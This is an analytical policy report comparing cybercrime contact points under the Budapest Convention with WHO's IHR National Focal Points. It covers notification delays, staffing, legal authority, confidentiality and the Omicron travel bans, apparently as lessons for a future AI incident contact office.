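On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China came across a public notice from the health commission in Wuhan about cases of viral pneumonia. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January 2020 and again on 2 January. On 3 January China replied that there were 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause.

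WHO's published chronology gives dates but no hours, so the reply could have taken anywhere from just over one day to just under three. Either way, the information was late under the 24-hour rule, though perhaps not by much. The table compares this with the time that passed beforehand. It starts on 8 December, the earliest symptom date in WHO's bulletin of 12 January, and uses the Chinese government's date of 27 December for a hospital's alert to the local health authorities.

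| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the first known symptoms to the hospital's alert | 8–27 December | 19 days |
| From the alert to the public notice in Wuhan | 27–31 December | 4 days |
| From the notice to WHO's request | 31 December–1 January | 1 day |
| From WHO's request to China's reply | 1–3 January | 2 days |

The exchange between WHO and China took two of the 26 days. A reply within 24 hours would have saved about one day. Researchers still dispute when the first patient fell ill, but moving that date by a week would not change these proportions much.

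Detection was the main problem in the first 19 days. A few cases of a new pneumonia in December look like ordinary winter illness, and no contact network can pass on what doctors have not yet noticed. The next four days were different because local officials had by then been told of something unusual. If China had informed WHO on 27 December, the warning would have arrived five days before WHO sent its first question. A faster verification procedure could not have recovered those days, since WHO did not yet know there was anything to verify.

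The reply of 3 January was also incomplete. It gave the number of patients but not the cause, and the Chinese authorities publicly identified the cause as a new coronavirus on 9 January. To test for the virus, laboratories abroad also needed its genetic sequence, which became public on 11 January. If a useful reply is one that lets other countries start testing, the action time was therefore much longer than two days.

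The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that the procedures for notification and declaring an emergency were much too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, 27 days after China's reply. The panel also criticized how governments responded to the warning, as many countries waited weeks before taking serious measures.

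## Who answers: staffing, skills and turnover

In 2008 some cybercrime contact points consisted of two officers with mobile phones, while France's was an office of 55 people. Larger offices generally had firmer arrangements for nights and weekends. Staffing one seat around the clock takes about five people, so most governments put an officer on call or use a desk that already runs all night. The health network's main staffing problem is continuity, because people leave and half of the offices surveyed in 2019 had no plan for training staff.

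### A few named officers or a specialised office

Countries answering the Council of Europe's 2008 questionnaire understood "contact point" in two ways. Bulgaria, Italy and Spain took it to mean two or three particular officers, while others took it to mean a whole specialised office, with 30 people in the Netherlands, 40 each in Norway and the United States, and 55 in France.

The figures for the larger offices exaggerate the difference because they count everyone in the unit. The 40 Americans were attorneys who worked on computer crime and intellectual property theft, and most of them probably spent little time on calls from abroad.

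When a contact point names two or three officers, foreign investigators know whom to ask for, and officials are more willing to help people they know. But cooperation may end when a named officer changes jobs, and some were hard to reach because they were busy with other work. Bosnia and Herzegovina took a particular risk by naming one man, the director of a regional office in Sarajevo, in its formal declaration under the treaty.

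A specialised office can survive the loss of any one member, train its staff properly and keep someone on duty. Its weakness is anonymity. Countries that listed only an institution in the directory, without names, seemed much less involved in the network. Anonymity may not be the cause, since a country with little interest in the network may not bother to supply names.

The Council of Europe also expected larger offices to offer more languages, but the answers it received don't support this. Bulgaria's two officers listed English, Russian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, while the 40 American attorneys listed only English.

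It recommended combining the two models in an office specialised in high-tech crime, with a few members identified by name. This was a judgement based on the questionnaire and discussions, as nobody had compared the results of the two models. Reply times from the same questionnaire offer some support. Norway and the Netherlands could preserve data within hours, while Bulgaria, Denmark and Italy, with two people each, normally took days or weeks to answer. Romania's five prosecutors were the exception and usually acted the same day. They could order preservation themselves, which suggests that staff numbers explain only part of the difference.

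### Five people for one seat

The number of people needed to keep one seat occupied at all hours follows from simple arithmetic. Assume a 40-hour week and nine weeks a year lost to holidays, illness and training:

- a week has 24 × 7 = 168 hours;
- each person works 43 weeks × 40 hours = 1,720 hours a year, or about 33 hours a week on average;
- 168 ÷ 33 is about 5.1 people.

With a 35-hour week, keeping one person on duty around the clock takes nearly six staff. This number doesn't allow for handovers between shifts or for a second person when two emergencies happen at once.

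Salaries are therefore the main cost of a contact point. The equipment is cheap. The Council of Europe found that an office needed little more than email, a fax machine and telephones. Most contact points in 2008 handled fewer than ten requests a year, and at that rate an office with five full-time staff would pay at least six months' salary for every request. A line for AI incidents might be used even less, so its staff would need other work between calls.

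Ten of the eleven contact points that reported their hours in 2008 closed at night and at weekends. The weekly hours in the table are calculated from their opening times.

| Contact point | Staff | Office hours per week | Cover at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 2 | 46 | Email and mobile phones |
| Denmark | 2 | 40 | Email link to the INTERPOL office in Copenhagen |
| Italy | 2 | 50 | Officers carried a smartphone or laptop |
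| Spain | 3 | 60 | Email |
| Romania | 5 | 40 | Mail to the chief prosecutor |
| Lithuania | 8 | 168 | Not needed |
| Hungary | Two units of 11 | 40 | Police duty service |
| Netherlands | 30 | 55 | On-call service |
| Norway | 40 | 40 | General police desk, which rang a specialist |
| United States | 40 | 45 | Attorney on duty |
| France | 55 | 50 | Police command staff |

Apart from Lithuania's, these offices were open for between 24 and 36 per cent of the week. Even in Spain, which had the longest hours of the ten, a request sent at a random time was about twice as likely to arrive when the office was closed as when it was open.

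The contact points with five or fewer staff relied on email or phones carried by officers. Those with more than twenty had a duty service, a staffed desk or someone on call. Lithuania reported being open at all hours with eight people, which is enough to keep one seat filled around the clock but leaves only about three people for other work. Its entry also listed a police communications centre, which may have covered the nights.

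An on-call rota costs much less than a night shift, but it is hard to sustain with two people. Each is on call every other week, and if each is away for nine weeks a year at different times, only one person is available for 18 weeks of the year. With five people, each is on call about one week in five. Georgia's cybercrime division, formed in December 2012, still ran its contact point around the clock through two officers' email and phones, according to the Council of Europe.

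An on-call officer also takes longer to start work than one already at a desk. The delay may be modest in Norway, because the country gave one to three hours as its time for preservation requests, with no separate figure for nights.

### Sharing a desk that is already open

Estonia avoids the cost of five extra salaries by using a desk that its police already run. At the network's 2023 meeting, its representatives described three levels, according to the Council of Europe:

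- an operational desk that also handles messages from INTERPOL, Europol and other police networks;
- a back office for legal assistance, missing persons and similar work;
- the cybercrime unit, which provides technical expertise when a case needs it.

Estonia reported no additional cost for round-the-clock cover. The police pay for the night shift, but they would need it for the other networks anyway. The same officer handles a case from the preservation request to the final request for evidence, so nobody has to relearn the facts partway through. Staff can also move a request to another channel if the sender chose the wrong one.

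The person who answers at night may know little about computers. The Council of Europe raised this concern in 2009 about contact points housed in national INTERPOL offices. Hungary and Slovakia addressed it by having those offices pass requests to specialists. The desk officer then mainly needs to recognise an urgent request and know which specialist to call.

Countries in the European Union have another reason to run their cybercrime contact point from a shared desk. A 2023 directive on information exchange between police forces requires each country to have a single contact point that operates at all hours, according to the European Parliament. Each country must also list the languages its contact point can use, which should include English, according to the eucrim article *Exchange of Information between Law Enforcement Authorities on New Footing*. The directive doesn't require governments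 to merge this office with their cybercrime contact point, but a government that keeps them separate has to staff two services overnight.

The network's October 2024 meeting recommended that countries in several networks consider using the same staff for all of them, the Council of Europe reported. At the same meeting, the head of operations at its cybercrime office told members to assign dedicated staff, available at all hours and with backup. Countries can follow both recommendations if "dedicated" means that the staff specialise in urgent foreign requests from any network, but not if it means that each network needs its own team.

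Denmark expanded its team from two people in 2008 to 15 by 2023: a head of section, seven police officers, two experts in open-source research and five administrative staff. The expansion was prompted by a 2018 investigation in which several police districts were handling sexual harassment cases against the same perpetrator without enough coordination. The team therefore had domestic work as well as foreign requests, which makes 15 salaries easier to justify. Denmark said the new structure had greatly improved its coordination, but it gave no reply times to compare with the one or two weeks it reported in 2008.

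### Which institution should house it

Police forces ran 71 per cent of the cybercrime contact points that the Council of Europe counted in November 2025. Security services, justice ministries and cybersecurity agencies ran three each.

The police share was higher in 2008, at 53 of 61. Prosecution services ran only six then, compared with 19 in 2025. The counts for the two years are not strictly comparable, because the 2008 count included members of the G8 network that had not joined the Budapest Convention.

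Police forces usually have more staff, better equipment and more specialised training than prosecutors, who are often better placed to take a case through the courts. Chile put its contact point in the public prosecutor's office because prosecutors lead investigations there. Norway's police unit also has prosecutorial functions, which the Council of Europe considered highly efficient, but other legal systems may not allow this arrangement.

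Romania has one contact point in the police and another in the prosecution service. Each can use its own channels, and the arrangement seemed to work well in 2008. But a foreign investigator may not know which to call, and if they call both, two teams may start work on the same request.

In 2009 the Council of Europe discouraged governments from choosing an intelligence service, a telecoms regulator or a computer emergency response team as their contact point. Such a body usually can't take the measures the network exists to provide, and foreign police may hesitate to cooperate fully with it. Forensic laboratories, which then ran the contact points in Brazil and Namibia, had excellent technical knowledge but were somewhat removed from police operations.

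Some governments have since chosen a body outside the police and prosecution service anyway. The Council of Europe (2023) listed Ghana's contact point under the country's Cyber Security Authority, and Ukraine has been changing its law so its Security Service can become a second contact point. The choice of body will matter more if contact points take on the emergency tasks in the Second Additional Protocol. The Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop where some EU countries said their police or prosecutors could take on these tasks, while others would first need new laws.

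A government has to tell the staff of whichever institution it chooses that they are the contact point. More staff would not have helped the body that did not know its government had named it, because nobody there knew that answering foreign requests was part of the job. In 2009 the Council of Europe suggested that a specific law could make contact points better known at home and more accountable. A 2003 Romanian law had already placed the country's contact point in the prosecutor's office and listed its duties.

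### Experience and turnover in the health network

Countries are more consistent in where they place their National Focal Points. In the 2019 survey by Packer and colleagues, 79 per cent of participating countries had put theirs in the health ministry. The rest had chosen a closely related ministry or a national institute for health or disease control.

Of the people who answered the survey, 59 per cent had worked at their focal point for five years or more, and two thirds of that group had been there for over eight years. Nearly 10 per cent of respondents had been there for less than a year.

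Interviews by the same research team give a less favourable picture. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) draws on the survey and 25 interviews. Focal points said in the interviews that turnover and absences made it hard to keep the work going continuously, and some said their offices were understaffed. In the survey, 31 per cent said that a staff shortage affected how promptly they notified WHO of an event.

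An office can have a long-serving member and still have high turnover. Each focal point chose who would complete the survey, and many probably chose their most experienced member. The 59 per cent therefore probably reflects how long one senior person had stayed, and the rest of the staff may have changed every year. Such an office can work well until the senior person leaves.

Other reports also mention turnover, though not all are independent evidence. *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, Dolea's presentation from WHO's secretariat for the Regulations, lists fast turnover and a lack of institutional memory among the focal points' problems, but the list comes from the same research project. An earlier review, prompted by the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, had already found high turnover. Dolea's presentation also reports that 146 focal points, or 74 per cent, confirmed or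 updated their contact details in 2022, although every state must do so each year. WHO could not be sure that the people listed for the other 50 still worked there.

### Training the next officer

Half of the countries surveyed in 2019 had no plan for the continued training of focal point staff. One respondent asked for more frequent training because staff changed so often. WHO offers courses and other help, but 19 per cent of respondents did not know about its online course and 24 per cent did not know about its knowledge-sharing networks. Workshops run by WHO's regional offices were the most popular form of help, and 85 per cent called them very or somewhat useful.

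Almost all respondents (96 per cent) said they had the expertise to discuss a notifiable event with WHO, though this measures confidence more than skill. About 12 per cent said they only partly used the official criteria for deciding whether to notify, did not use them or were unsure. Focal points also told Wilson and colleagues that WHO's general training materials were less useful for chemical, radiation and nuclear events, which most health officials rarely handle.

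Workshops train individuals, who can then leave. *Evaluation of a cross-border field simulation exercise* examined an outbreak exercise at Namanga, on the Kenya-Tanzania border. By the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, most of the people trained there were no longer there. A veterinary officer said that the same people were trained repeatedly and then left for international organisations, taking their knowledge with them. The participants were not focal point staff, but a small office that sends the same person to every workshop runs the same risk.

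The Council of Europe runs cybercrime exercises and helps countries write standard operating procedures. In August 2025 it held an exercise in Fiji for five Pacific countries, with support from Serbia's contact point, and it scheduled another in Kenya for that November, with support from France's. As of November 2025, it also planned to help Fiji finish its procedures and Costa Rica develop its own. With a written procedure, a new officer can look up which judge to call on a Saturday night, even if the colleague who used to know has left.

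## What a contact point may do without asking

Some contact points can act on their own authority, while others must wait for approval, which limits how fast they can respond. In 2008 an officer in Norway could order a company to keep its logs, while one in Italy first had to obtain a judicial order. In public health, more than a third of National Focal Points in 2019 needed clearance from other ministries before they could notify WHO of a dangerous event.

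### The tasks in Article 35

Article 35 of the Budapest Convention accepts both arrangements. The table shows how the tasks divided in 2008, according to the Council of Europe.

| Task | Could the contact point act alone? | What it needed otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Technical advice | Yes, in all 11 countries that answered | – |
| Legal information, such as the conditions for a formal request | Yes, in all but Bulgaria | Not stated |
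| Preserving data | Yes in Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Norway, Spain and the United States | Approval from a prosecutor or judge in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands |
| Locating suspects | In some countries | A formal request from abroad |
| Collecting evidence | Rarely | A formal request, and often approval from a prosecutor or judge |

Tasks further down the table intrude more on someone's privacy or liberty, and a contact point could do less of that work alone. The information investigators most often wanted urgently, who was behind an internet or email address, was near the bottom. National rules protect that information, so a contact point could rarely pass it on informally.

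All 11 contact points said they had the authority to order data preservation, although the United States added "where appropriate". But elsewhere in the same questionnaire, Italy and the Netherlands said they asked a judicial authority or prosecutor first, so the answers on authority are less reliable than they look. Those two may have taken the question to mean whether they could get data preserved at all. A better question for a directory would be whether the officer on duty at night can give the order without anyone else's approval.

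Contact points that could act without permission weren't always faster. Denmark's could approach a company directly but was much slower than the Dutch one, which needed a prosecutor's permission and could still finish within a few hours. The Dutch office and the national prosecutor spoke by phone every day and met every week. Approval takes little time if the person who gives it is easy to reach and already knows the office, but it can take a weekend if the officer has to find a judge who has never heard of the network.

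Authority can also be a problem for the country that sends the request. In 2008 the Dutch contact point wanted a formal request signed by a prosecutor in the requesting country, which a police office can't produce by itself. In its *Opinion of the T-CY on the competent authority* (2017), the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention Committee concluded that a country may not refuse a preservation request solely because a foreign police authority issued it, if the police acted within their own law. The committee warned that insisting on a judicial authority would "jeopardise the functioning" of the network, because most contact points are police offices. The receiving country's law still determines who must approve the preservation itself.

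### Preservation law since 2008

A contact point can order only what its national law provides for. In 2008 more than half of the countries in the combined directory appeared to have no law on the rapid preservation of data. Some of them, particularly in south-eastern Europe, had already ratified the Budapest Convention, which requires such a law. Their contact points could answer the phone and give advice, but they could not reliably get data preserved quickly, which was the network's main purpose.

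By 2017 the Convention's members were doing better. Most of the states that replied to a questionnaire said they complied with its requirements, according to the Council of Europe's *Assessment report on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2017). The report listed 20 whose law expressly provided for preservation. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia and France relied on implied powers instead. Hungary, Mauritius and Turkey either required a full mutual legal assistance request before preserving anything, which defeats the purpose of preservation, or fell short of the Convention in some other way.

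Implied powers can work well. France's contact point, one of the quicker offices in 2008, reported that it could simply email a provider. But an email without a clear legal basis depends more on the company's goodwill, and a small server-rental firm that has never dealt with a police request may ask its lawyer first. The committee recommended that countries strongly consider a written provision, in either a statute or a regulation.

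The latest figures cover the whole world but are less precise. According to the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026), 104 of 193 UN member states, or 54 per cent, had specific powers to secure electronic evidence "largely in place" by December 2025, up from 50 in January 2013. The share was 77 per cent in Europe and 29 per cent in Asia. Africa made the largest gain, from five countries to 27.

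The figures of just under half of countries in 2008 and just over half in 2025 don't show how far preservation law has spread, because they measure different things. The 2008 estimate concerned one power in the countries listed in the directory. The 2025 count includes countries outside the network and covers a group of powers, among them search, seizure and the interception of messages. A state with a good preservation law could be left out of the count because it had no law on interception. The share of network members that can preserve data is therefore probably well above 54 per cent, but the count doesn't give it. The Council of Europe's *Assessing the implementation of the Budapest Convention*, a list of the committee's reviews, shows that the last reports devoted to preservation date from June 2015, before many current members joined.

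Governments sometimes delay these laws on purpose. The Council of Europe found that some were reluctant to create special powers before their police and courts could use them. This caution is understandable, but until the laws pass, a contact point can take calls but has little power to act on them.

### Romania's written powers

The 2003 law that placed Romania's contact point in the prosecutor's office also spelled out what the office could do. Article 62 gave it three duties:

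- to give foreign contact points specialised assistance and information about Romanian law;
- to order the rapid preservation of data, and the seizure of objects containing data, when a competent foreign authority asked for it;
- to carry out formal requests for evidence, or help other Romanian authorities do so.

Another article allowed preservation orders only for data in danger of being destroyed or altered, according to the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database of national cyber laws. During an investigation, the prosecutor had to give reasons for the order. It could last up to 90 days and be extended once, by up to 30 days. Once a case was in court, only the court could make the order. The company had to preserve the data immediately and keep the matter confidential.

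In 2008 the prosecutors at Romania's first contact point checked where a foreign request came from and whether it complied with Romanian law, registered it and issued the order, normally on the same day. Nobody had to decide at night whether the office was allowed to act. The second contact point, in the police, could not issue the order itself and needed the prosecutors' approval.

Most governments would not need a special law to do this. The Council of Europe concluded that an existing body with the authority to investigate cybercrime and cooperate with foreign police needed no separate legal basis to serve as a contact point. A new office may need one because it has no existing powers to rely on.

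### Clearance in the health network

A National Focal Point usually needs the rest of its government to give it facts about an event and permission to report it. In the 2019 survey by Packer and colleagues, over 35 per cent of respondents said that officials in other ministries and agencies had to clear their notifications to WHO. Another 15 per cent had never reported an event and did not say whether they needed clearance. Excluding that group, the share that needed clearance is about 41 per cent.

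In response to a separate question, 41 per cent said their office's lack of authority to notify affected timeliness. The researchers did not report how many of these offices also needed clearance, or how long clearance took. Clearance may sometimes be useful, for example when the agriculture ministry corrects a mistaken report about infected poultry. But the ministry that checks the facts may also stand to lose from publicity.

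General questions about capability can hide this problem. In the same survey, 79 per cent of respondents strongly believed that their focal point could send urgent messages about an event to WHO. That share and the 35 per cent add up to 114 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent gave both answers. Their focal points could reach WHO but still needed someone's permission to send a notification.

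To get the facts, a focal point needs colleagues who know it exists. Only 55 per cent of respondents thought most or all of their colleagues in relevant ministries and agencies knew how and when to involve it. More than 10 per cent said their country had no procedures for timely communication with those bodies, and nearly 10 per cent had no access to the ministries and decision-makers they needed. The committee that reviewed the Ebola response had also found that senior officials knew little about the focal points' role.

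Cybercrime contact points had the same difficulty in 2008, when the Council of Europe said many were unknown to their own national authorities and called this a major problem. Some offices that handled mutual legal assistance had never heard of their country's contact point.

### When the event is outside the usual field

Exercise Crystal, WHO's simulation in the Western Pacific, provides some evidence of how focal points handle unfamiliar subjects. The table shows the results since 2016, except 2019, when the exercise produced no figure for contact with other sectors.

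| Year | Invented event | Took part | Notified WHO | Supplied information for other states | Contacted another sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | New coronavirus | 28 | 79% | 75% | 64% |
| 2017 | New influenza in cats and people | 30 | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 2018 | Deliberate release of a bacterium | 30 | 87% | 80% | 53% |
| 2020 | Possible side effects of a vaccine | 27 | 93% | 78% | 74% |
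| 2021 | New influenza | 27 | 78% | 70% | 81% |
| 2022 | New influenza | 24 | 96% | 100% | 88% |
| 2023 | Radiological event | 33 | 91% | 42% | 52% |
| 2024 | Oropouche virus | 35 | 57% | 89% | 66% |

In 2023, 30 of the 33 participants notified WHO of the radiological event, but only 17 contacted another sector and only 14 supplied the information other governments would need to respond.

The unfamiliar scenario is an obvious explanation. A health ministry can describe an influenza outbreak from its own records, but it has to ask a nuclear regulator or similar body for radiation measurements. Contact with other sectors was almost as low in 2018, when the scenario involved a deliberate release and the police would have held much of the information. The rate was 80 per cent or more in the three influenza scenarios.

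A change in participants might also have lowered the results, since nine more countries and areas took part in 2023 than in 2022. WHO invited 37 both times, so at least 24 + 33 − 37 = 20 took part in both years. All 24 participants supplied information about influenza in 2022, so at least six offices that did so then failed to do so for radiation in 2023. The change in participants therefore can't explain the whole drop in supplying information. It could explain all of the decline in contact with other sectors, though, because the number of offices that made contact fell only from 21 to 17, and as many as four of the 2022 participants may not have taken part in 2023.

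How WHO's staff count these contacts may also matter. They see only emails, sent either to a colleague playing the other government departments or to an agency chosen for the exercise, so a focal point's phone call to its country's radiation regulator isn't counted. Monitoring methods have also varied over the years.

The 2024 results are a further reason for caution. The scenario was an outbreak of an insect-borne virus, well within a health ministry's field, yet the share that notified WHO fell to 57 per cent while the share that supplied information rose to 89 per cent. Nobody has published an explanation. Since results can change that much in an ordinary outbreak, a single radiological exercise can't prove that its subject caused the drop in its results. The radiological subject is still the most likely main cause of the missing information, because offices that had supplied it a year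 earlier could not do so in that exercise.

The high notification rates probably also overstate how well the focal points would perform in a real leak. A minister has little reason to hold up an email about an invented leak, but offices that need clearance would have to get it before sending a notification about a real one.

An office that handles AI incidents would face unfamiliar subjects more often than a health ministry does. One call might concern a power grid and the next a biology laboratory, and the office would need to get the facts from a different agency each time.

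### The National IHR Authority

In June 2024 WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations to require each state to name a second kind of office, a National IHR Authority, to coordinate how the country carries out the Regulations. The change took effect for most states in September 2025. States that needed more time to adjust their laws could ask for another 12 months, according to *Considerations for the Establishment of National IHR Authorities*, a brief for governments from the public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives.

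The new authority works at a political level. It should have access to the country's top decision-makers and bring together ministries such as health, agriculture and transport. It monitors plans and budgets and reports to WHO on the country's preparedness. The focal point remains the channel for urgent messages to and from WHO. A government may give both roles to one office or to separate offices. Switzerland, which proposed the change, said it did not necessarily require a new institution.

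The case for two offices is that the jobs differ. Negotiating a budget with the finance ministry takes months and requires seniority, whereas answering WHO at night requires someone who is awake and knows the facts. An official senior enough to instruct other ministries is unlikely to staff a duty desk. A separate authority could also negotiate data-sharing agreements in advance, so that the focal point knows whom to call at the nuclear regulator and the regulator knows it has to answer.

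However, a second office can also delay messages. The amendments leave the focal point's functions unchanged, so they do not by themselves free it from seeking clearance. A government could send every notification through the new authority first, which would add a step for the focal points that already lack power. Each office can also assume that the other will act. One respondent to the 2019 survey explained a failure to notify by saying that the office was only the secondary focal point, so the task was "not my responsibility".

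A small island state may be unable to separate the focal point from the authority, because the same few people would staff both offices. For larger countries, separation makes sense if the legal text lets the focal point notify WHO without waiting for the authority's approval. Resolve to Save Lives suggests that governments consider having the head of state or government issue that text, since other ministries are then more likely to respect it. Exercise Crystal's published results end in 2024, so they can't show whether the new authorities have made any difference.

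### Authority in advance and the risk of mistakes

Prior authority saves time because a government decides in advance what the contact point may do, instead of debating it during each emergency. But a junior officer might then commit the country to something its ministers would have refused.

How much that matters depends on the action. Let *p* be the chance that a request turns out to be unjustified, and *C* the harm from acting on an unjustified request. Let *q* be the chance that the data disappear while the officer waits for approval of a justified one, and *L* the resulting loss. Acting at once does less harm on average if

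*p* × *C* < (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L*

Suppose one request in five is unjustified and one delay in ten loses the data. Acting at once is better if losing the data would be more than two and a half times as harmful as acting on an unjustified request. These numbers are invented, but preservation should easily meet that condition, because if the officer is wrong, a company has kept some files two months longer than necessary and nobody abroad has seen them.

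Disclosure is different because no one can take the information back. A health notification is also hard to undo, because trading partners may react before a correction arrives. A government could still let its focal point report confirmed facts, such as the place, date and number of patients, while ministers decide what to say about the cause. A dispute over the cause would then not delay the first warning.

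Even preserving data sometimes requires judgement. A police officer on night duty is poorly placed to decide whether a request concerns a political offence or threatens the country's essential interests, both of which are grounds for refusal. One solution is to let the officer handle routine requests and call a named official about doubtful ones. Another is a temporary order that a more senior authority can review later. Norway had a similar arrangement in 2008 for collecting traffic data live, which required either a court order or a temporary order from the chief of police.

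If a contact point promises to preserve logs before getting a judge's approval, and the judge then refuses, the foreign investigators may already have given up other ways of saving them. A directory that lists what each office can do alone, and whose approval it needs for the rest, would make such promises less likely.

Finally, an office that can act on a single message is vulnerable to forged ones. Someone impersonating a foreign police force could make a company hold data, or could find out that an investigation exists. Romania's prosecutors checked the origin of each request before they issued an order. The simplest check is to call the sender back on the number in the directory, which takes a minute if the number works.

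## Why governments hold information back

A government is more likely to be open with foreign officials if it trusts that the caller is genuine, that the message will stay confidential and that other governments won't punish it for what it reveals. Cybercrime contact points have simple ways to verify a caller's identity, but confidentiality and protection from penalties are harder to provide. For example, South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and four days later 56 countries had travel measures in force against it.

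### Checking that the caller is genuine

In 2008 most cybercrime contact points accepted requests by email, fax or scanned letter if they could verify the sender, according to the Council of Europe. An email from a police or ministry address is reasonable evidence of the sender's identity, because the sender needs an account on that government's system. A signed and stamped letter is weaker evidence, since anyone with a scanner can copy a letterhead, but a prosecutor who has to approve the request may want one for the file. If the directory names an officer whom the duty staff have met, they may also recognise the officer's voice on the phone.

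The Council of Europe worried about the personal webmail accounts in the directory because they were less secure, confidential and reliable than official ones. The recipient can't tell from the address whether the sender works for the police, and the government can't close the account when the officer leaves. Some contact points had a secure communication system but didn't necessarily use it for these requests.

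WHO advises National Focal Points to use a shared official address that shows their role. It estimates that about 20 per cent of the staff mainly responsible change each year, which would mean a new person at roughly 39 of the 196 focal points. With that much turnover, recognising a colleague's voice is a weak safeguard.

It is even weaker now that software can imitate a voice from a short recording and write a fluent official letter. An impostor with such software still can't answer a ministry's telephone, so calling back on the directory number remains a good check wherever that number works.

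If nobody answers its call, a cybercrime contact point can still have the data preserved and tell the sender nothing until it has confirmed who they are, so someone who forged a request would learn very little.

### What focal points said in 2019

Packer and colleagues asked National Focal Points how much each of 11 listed factors affected the timeliness of their notifications to WHO. The table shows ten of the factors.

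| Factor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the information, such as passing it to other countries | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report an event | 53% |
| Concern about the confidentiality of reports to WHO | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Possible damage to the country's public image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
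| Possible damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |
| Too little capacity for surveillance or detection | 31% |

Each percentage is the share of respondents who rated a factor as affecting their timeliness. An office could name several factors, so the figures add up to far more than 100. The 40 per cent for public image is not the share of reports that were late for that reason, or the share of governments that hide outbreaks. The paper's text doesn't give the minimum rating that counted, so the 53 per cent may include offices that held a report back for days and others that hesitated for an hour.

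Only 5 per cent of respondents said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. One gave "maybe fear of its impact" as the reason. This suggests that these worries delay reports more often than they suppress them. But the survey may undercount suppressed reports, because officials have good reason not to admit to breaking a treaty, even anonymously, and a focal point may never hear about an outbreak that a minister has decided to keep quiet.

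Concern about how WHO will use information ranks well above concern about trade, but the two overlap. The survey's example of such use was sharing the information with other countries, which are the ones that impose trade and travel restrictions.

Some governments also object to who profits from what they share. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with WHO's laboratory network after learning that drug companies were patenting modified strains of its virus, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021). A promise of confidentiality would not have met this objection. In 2011 WHO introduced a framework meant to secure access to influenza viruses in return for distributing vaccines more fairly.

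### Keeping a message confidential

In a cybercrime case, the main risk is that the suspect finds out. Article 29 of the Budapest Convention therefore requires a country asked to preserve data to warn the requesting country promptly if it believes that doing so would threaten the investigation's confidentiality or otherwise harm it. The requesting country then decides whether to go ahead. For example, if the owner of a small server-rental firm is likely to tip off a customer, investigators may prefer to wait for a search warrant.

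In health, the information itself is sensitive. Under Article 11 of the International Health Regulations, WHO generally can't share a notification with other states without the reporting state's agreement until a condition such as confirmed international spread is met. WHO then posts alerts on its password-protected Event Information Site, which also lists the focal points' contact details.

The site can keep an alert from journalists and financial markets for a while, but it offers little protection against travel bans because its readers work for the governments that can close their borders. Even with the site in place, 45 per cent of focal points expressed concern about confidentiality in 2019, though the share might have been higher without it.

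### The Omicron travel bans

The early dates in this table come from WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021), and the count of countries comes from WHO's travel advice of 30 November (2021).

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 November | Health workers collect the earliest known sample |
| 24 November | South Africa reports the variant to WHO |
| 25 November | South Africa's health minister and scientists announce it publicly |
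| 26 November | WHO names it Omicron, and the United States suspends entry for noncitizens who have recently been in any of eight southern African countries |
| 28 November | 56 countries have travel measures meant to delay its arrival |
| 15 December | The United Kingdom lifts its ban on travel from southern Africa |

By the time the British ban ended, Omicron was the dominant strain in the United Kingdom, according to *Omicron*, a review of the episode.

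The variant had already spread widely when the bans began. *Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data* counted 1,043 Omicron samples that 38 countries had collected by 26 November. Laboratories had publicly shared only 76 sequences by then, from three countries. On 30 November the Netherlands reported finding Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement, according to The Hindu's *Coronavirus*.

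Many of the other countries' laboratories had probably not finished sequencing their samples, so those countries were not necessarily hiding anything. But governments deciding on 26 November whose travellers to ban knew only which countries had found the variant and reported it. The bans also hit some of those countries' neighbours. The African Union objected that most closures targeted only southern Africa, including countries with no evidence of Omicron. Quartz's *Omicron travel bans penalize South Africa for being transparent* reported that South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

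*Ethics and governance challenges related to genomic data sharing in southern Africa* (Moodley, Cengiz and colleagues, 2022) describes the consequences. Tourism suffered, and some scientists received death threats. The travel bans also slowed research that would have helped the countries imposing them, because a laboratory in San Diego could not send researchers in Cape Town the materials they needed to study the variant. Many bans imposed over the earlier Beta variant, which South African scientists had identified in October 2020, were still in place even though another variant had long since replaced it.

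Moodley and colleagues argue that this experience will make people less willing to share data. One of them led the team that identified Omicron, so they are not neutral, but WHO gave the same warning in its travel advice. *The evolving SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Africa*, a 2022 study of genetic surveillance, attributes some countries' reluctance to share data promptly to fear of travel bans, but it does not count them. No published study appears to have compared countries' willingness to report before and after the bans.

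South Africa's conduct is evidence against the simplest version of the argument. It faced travel bans after reporting Beta and still reported Omicron promptly. Other governments may not behave the same way, because South Africa had a strong network of scientists who were committed to publishing. A health ministry that controls its country's only sequencing laboratory could more easily have delayed reporting.

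### Why other governments keep imposing bans

The United States wanted to delay Omicron's arrival while it strengthened its public health measures, according to *SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant*, a report from its disease control agency. Neither it nor the other governments that closed their borders meant the closures as punishment.

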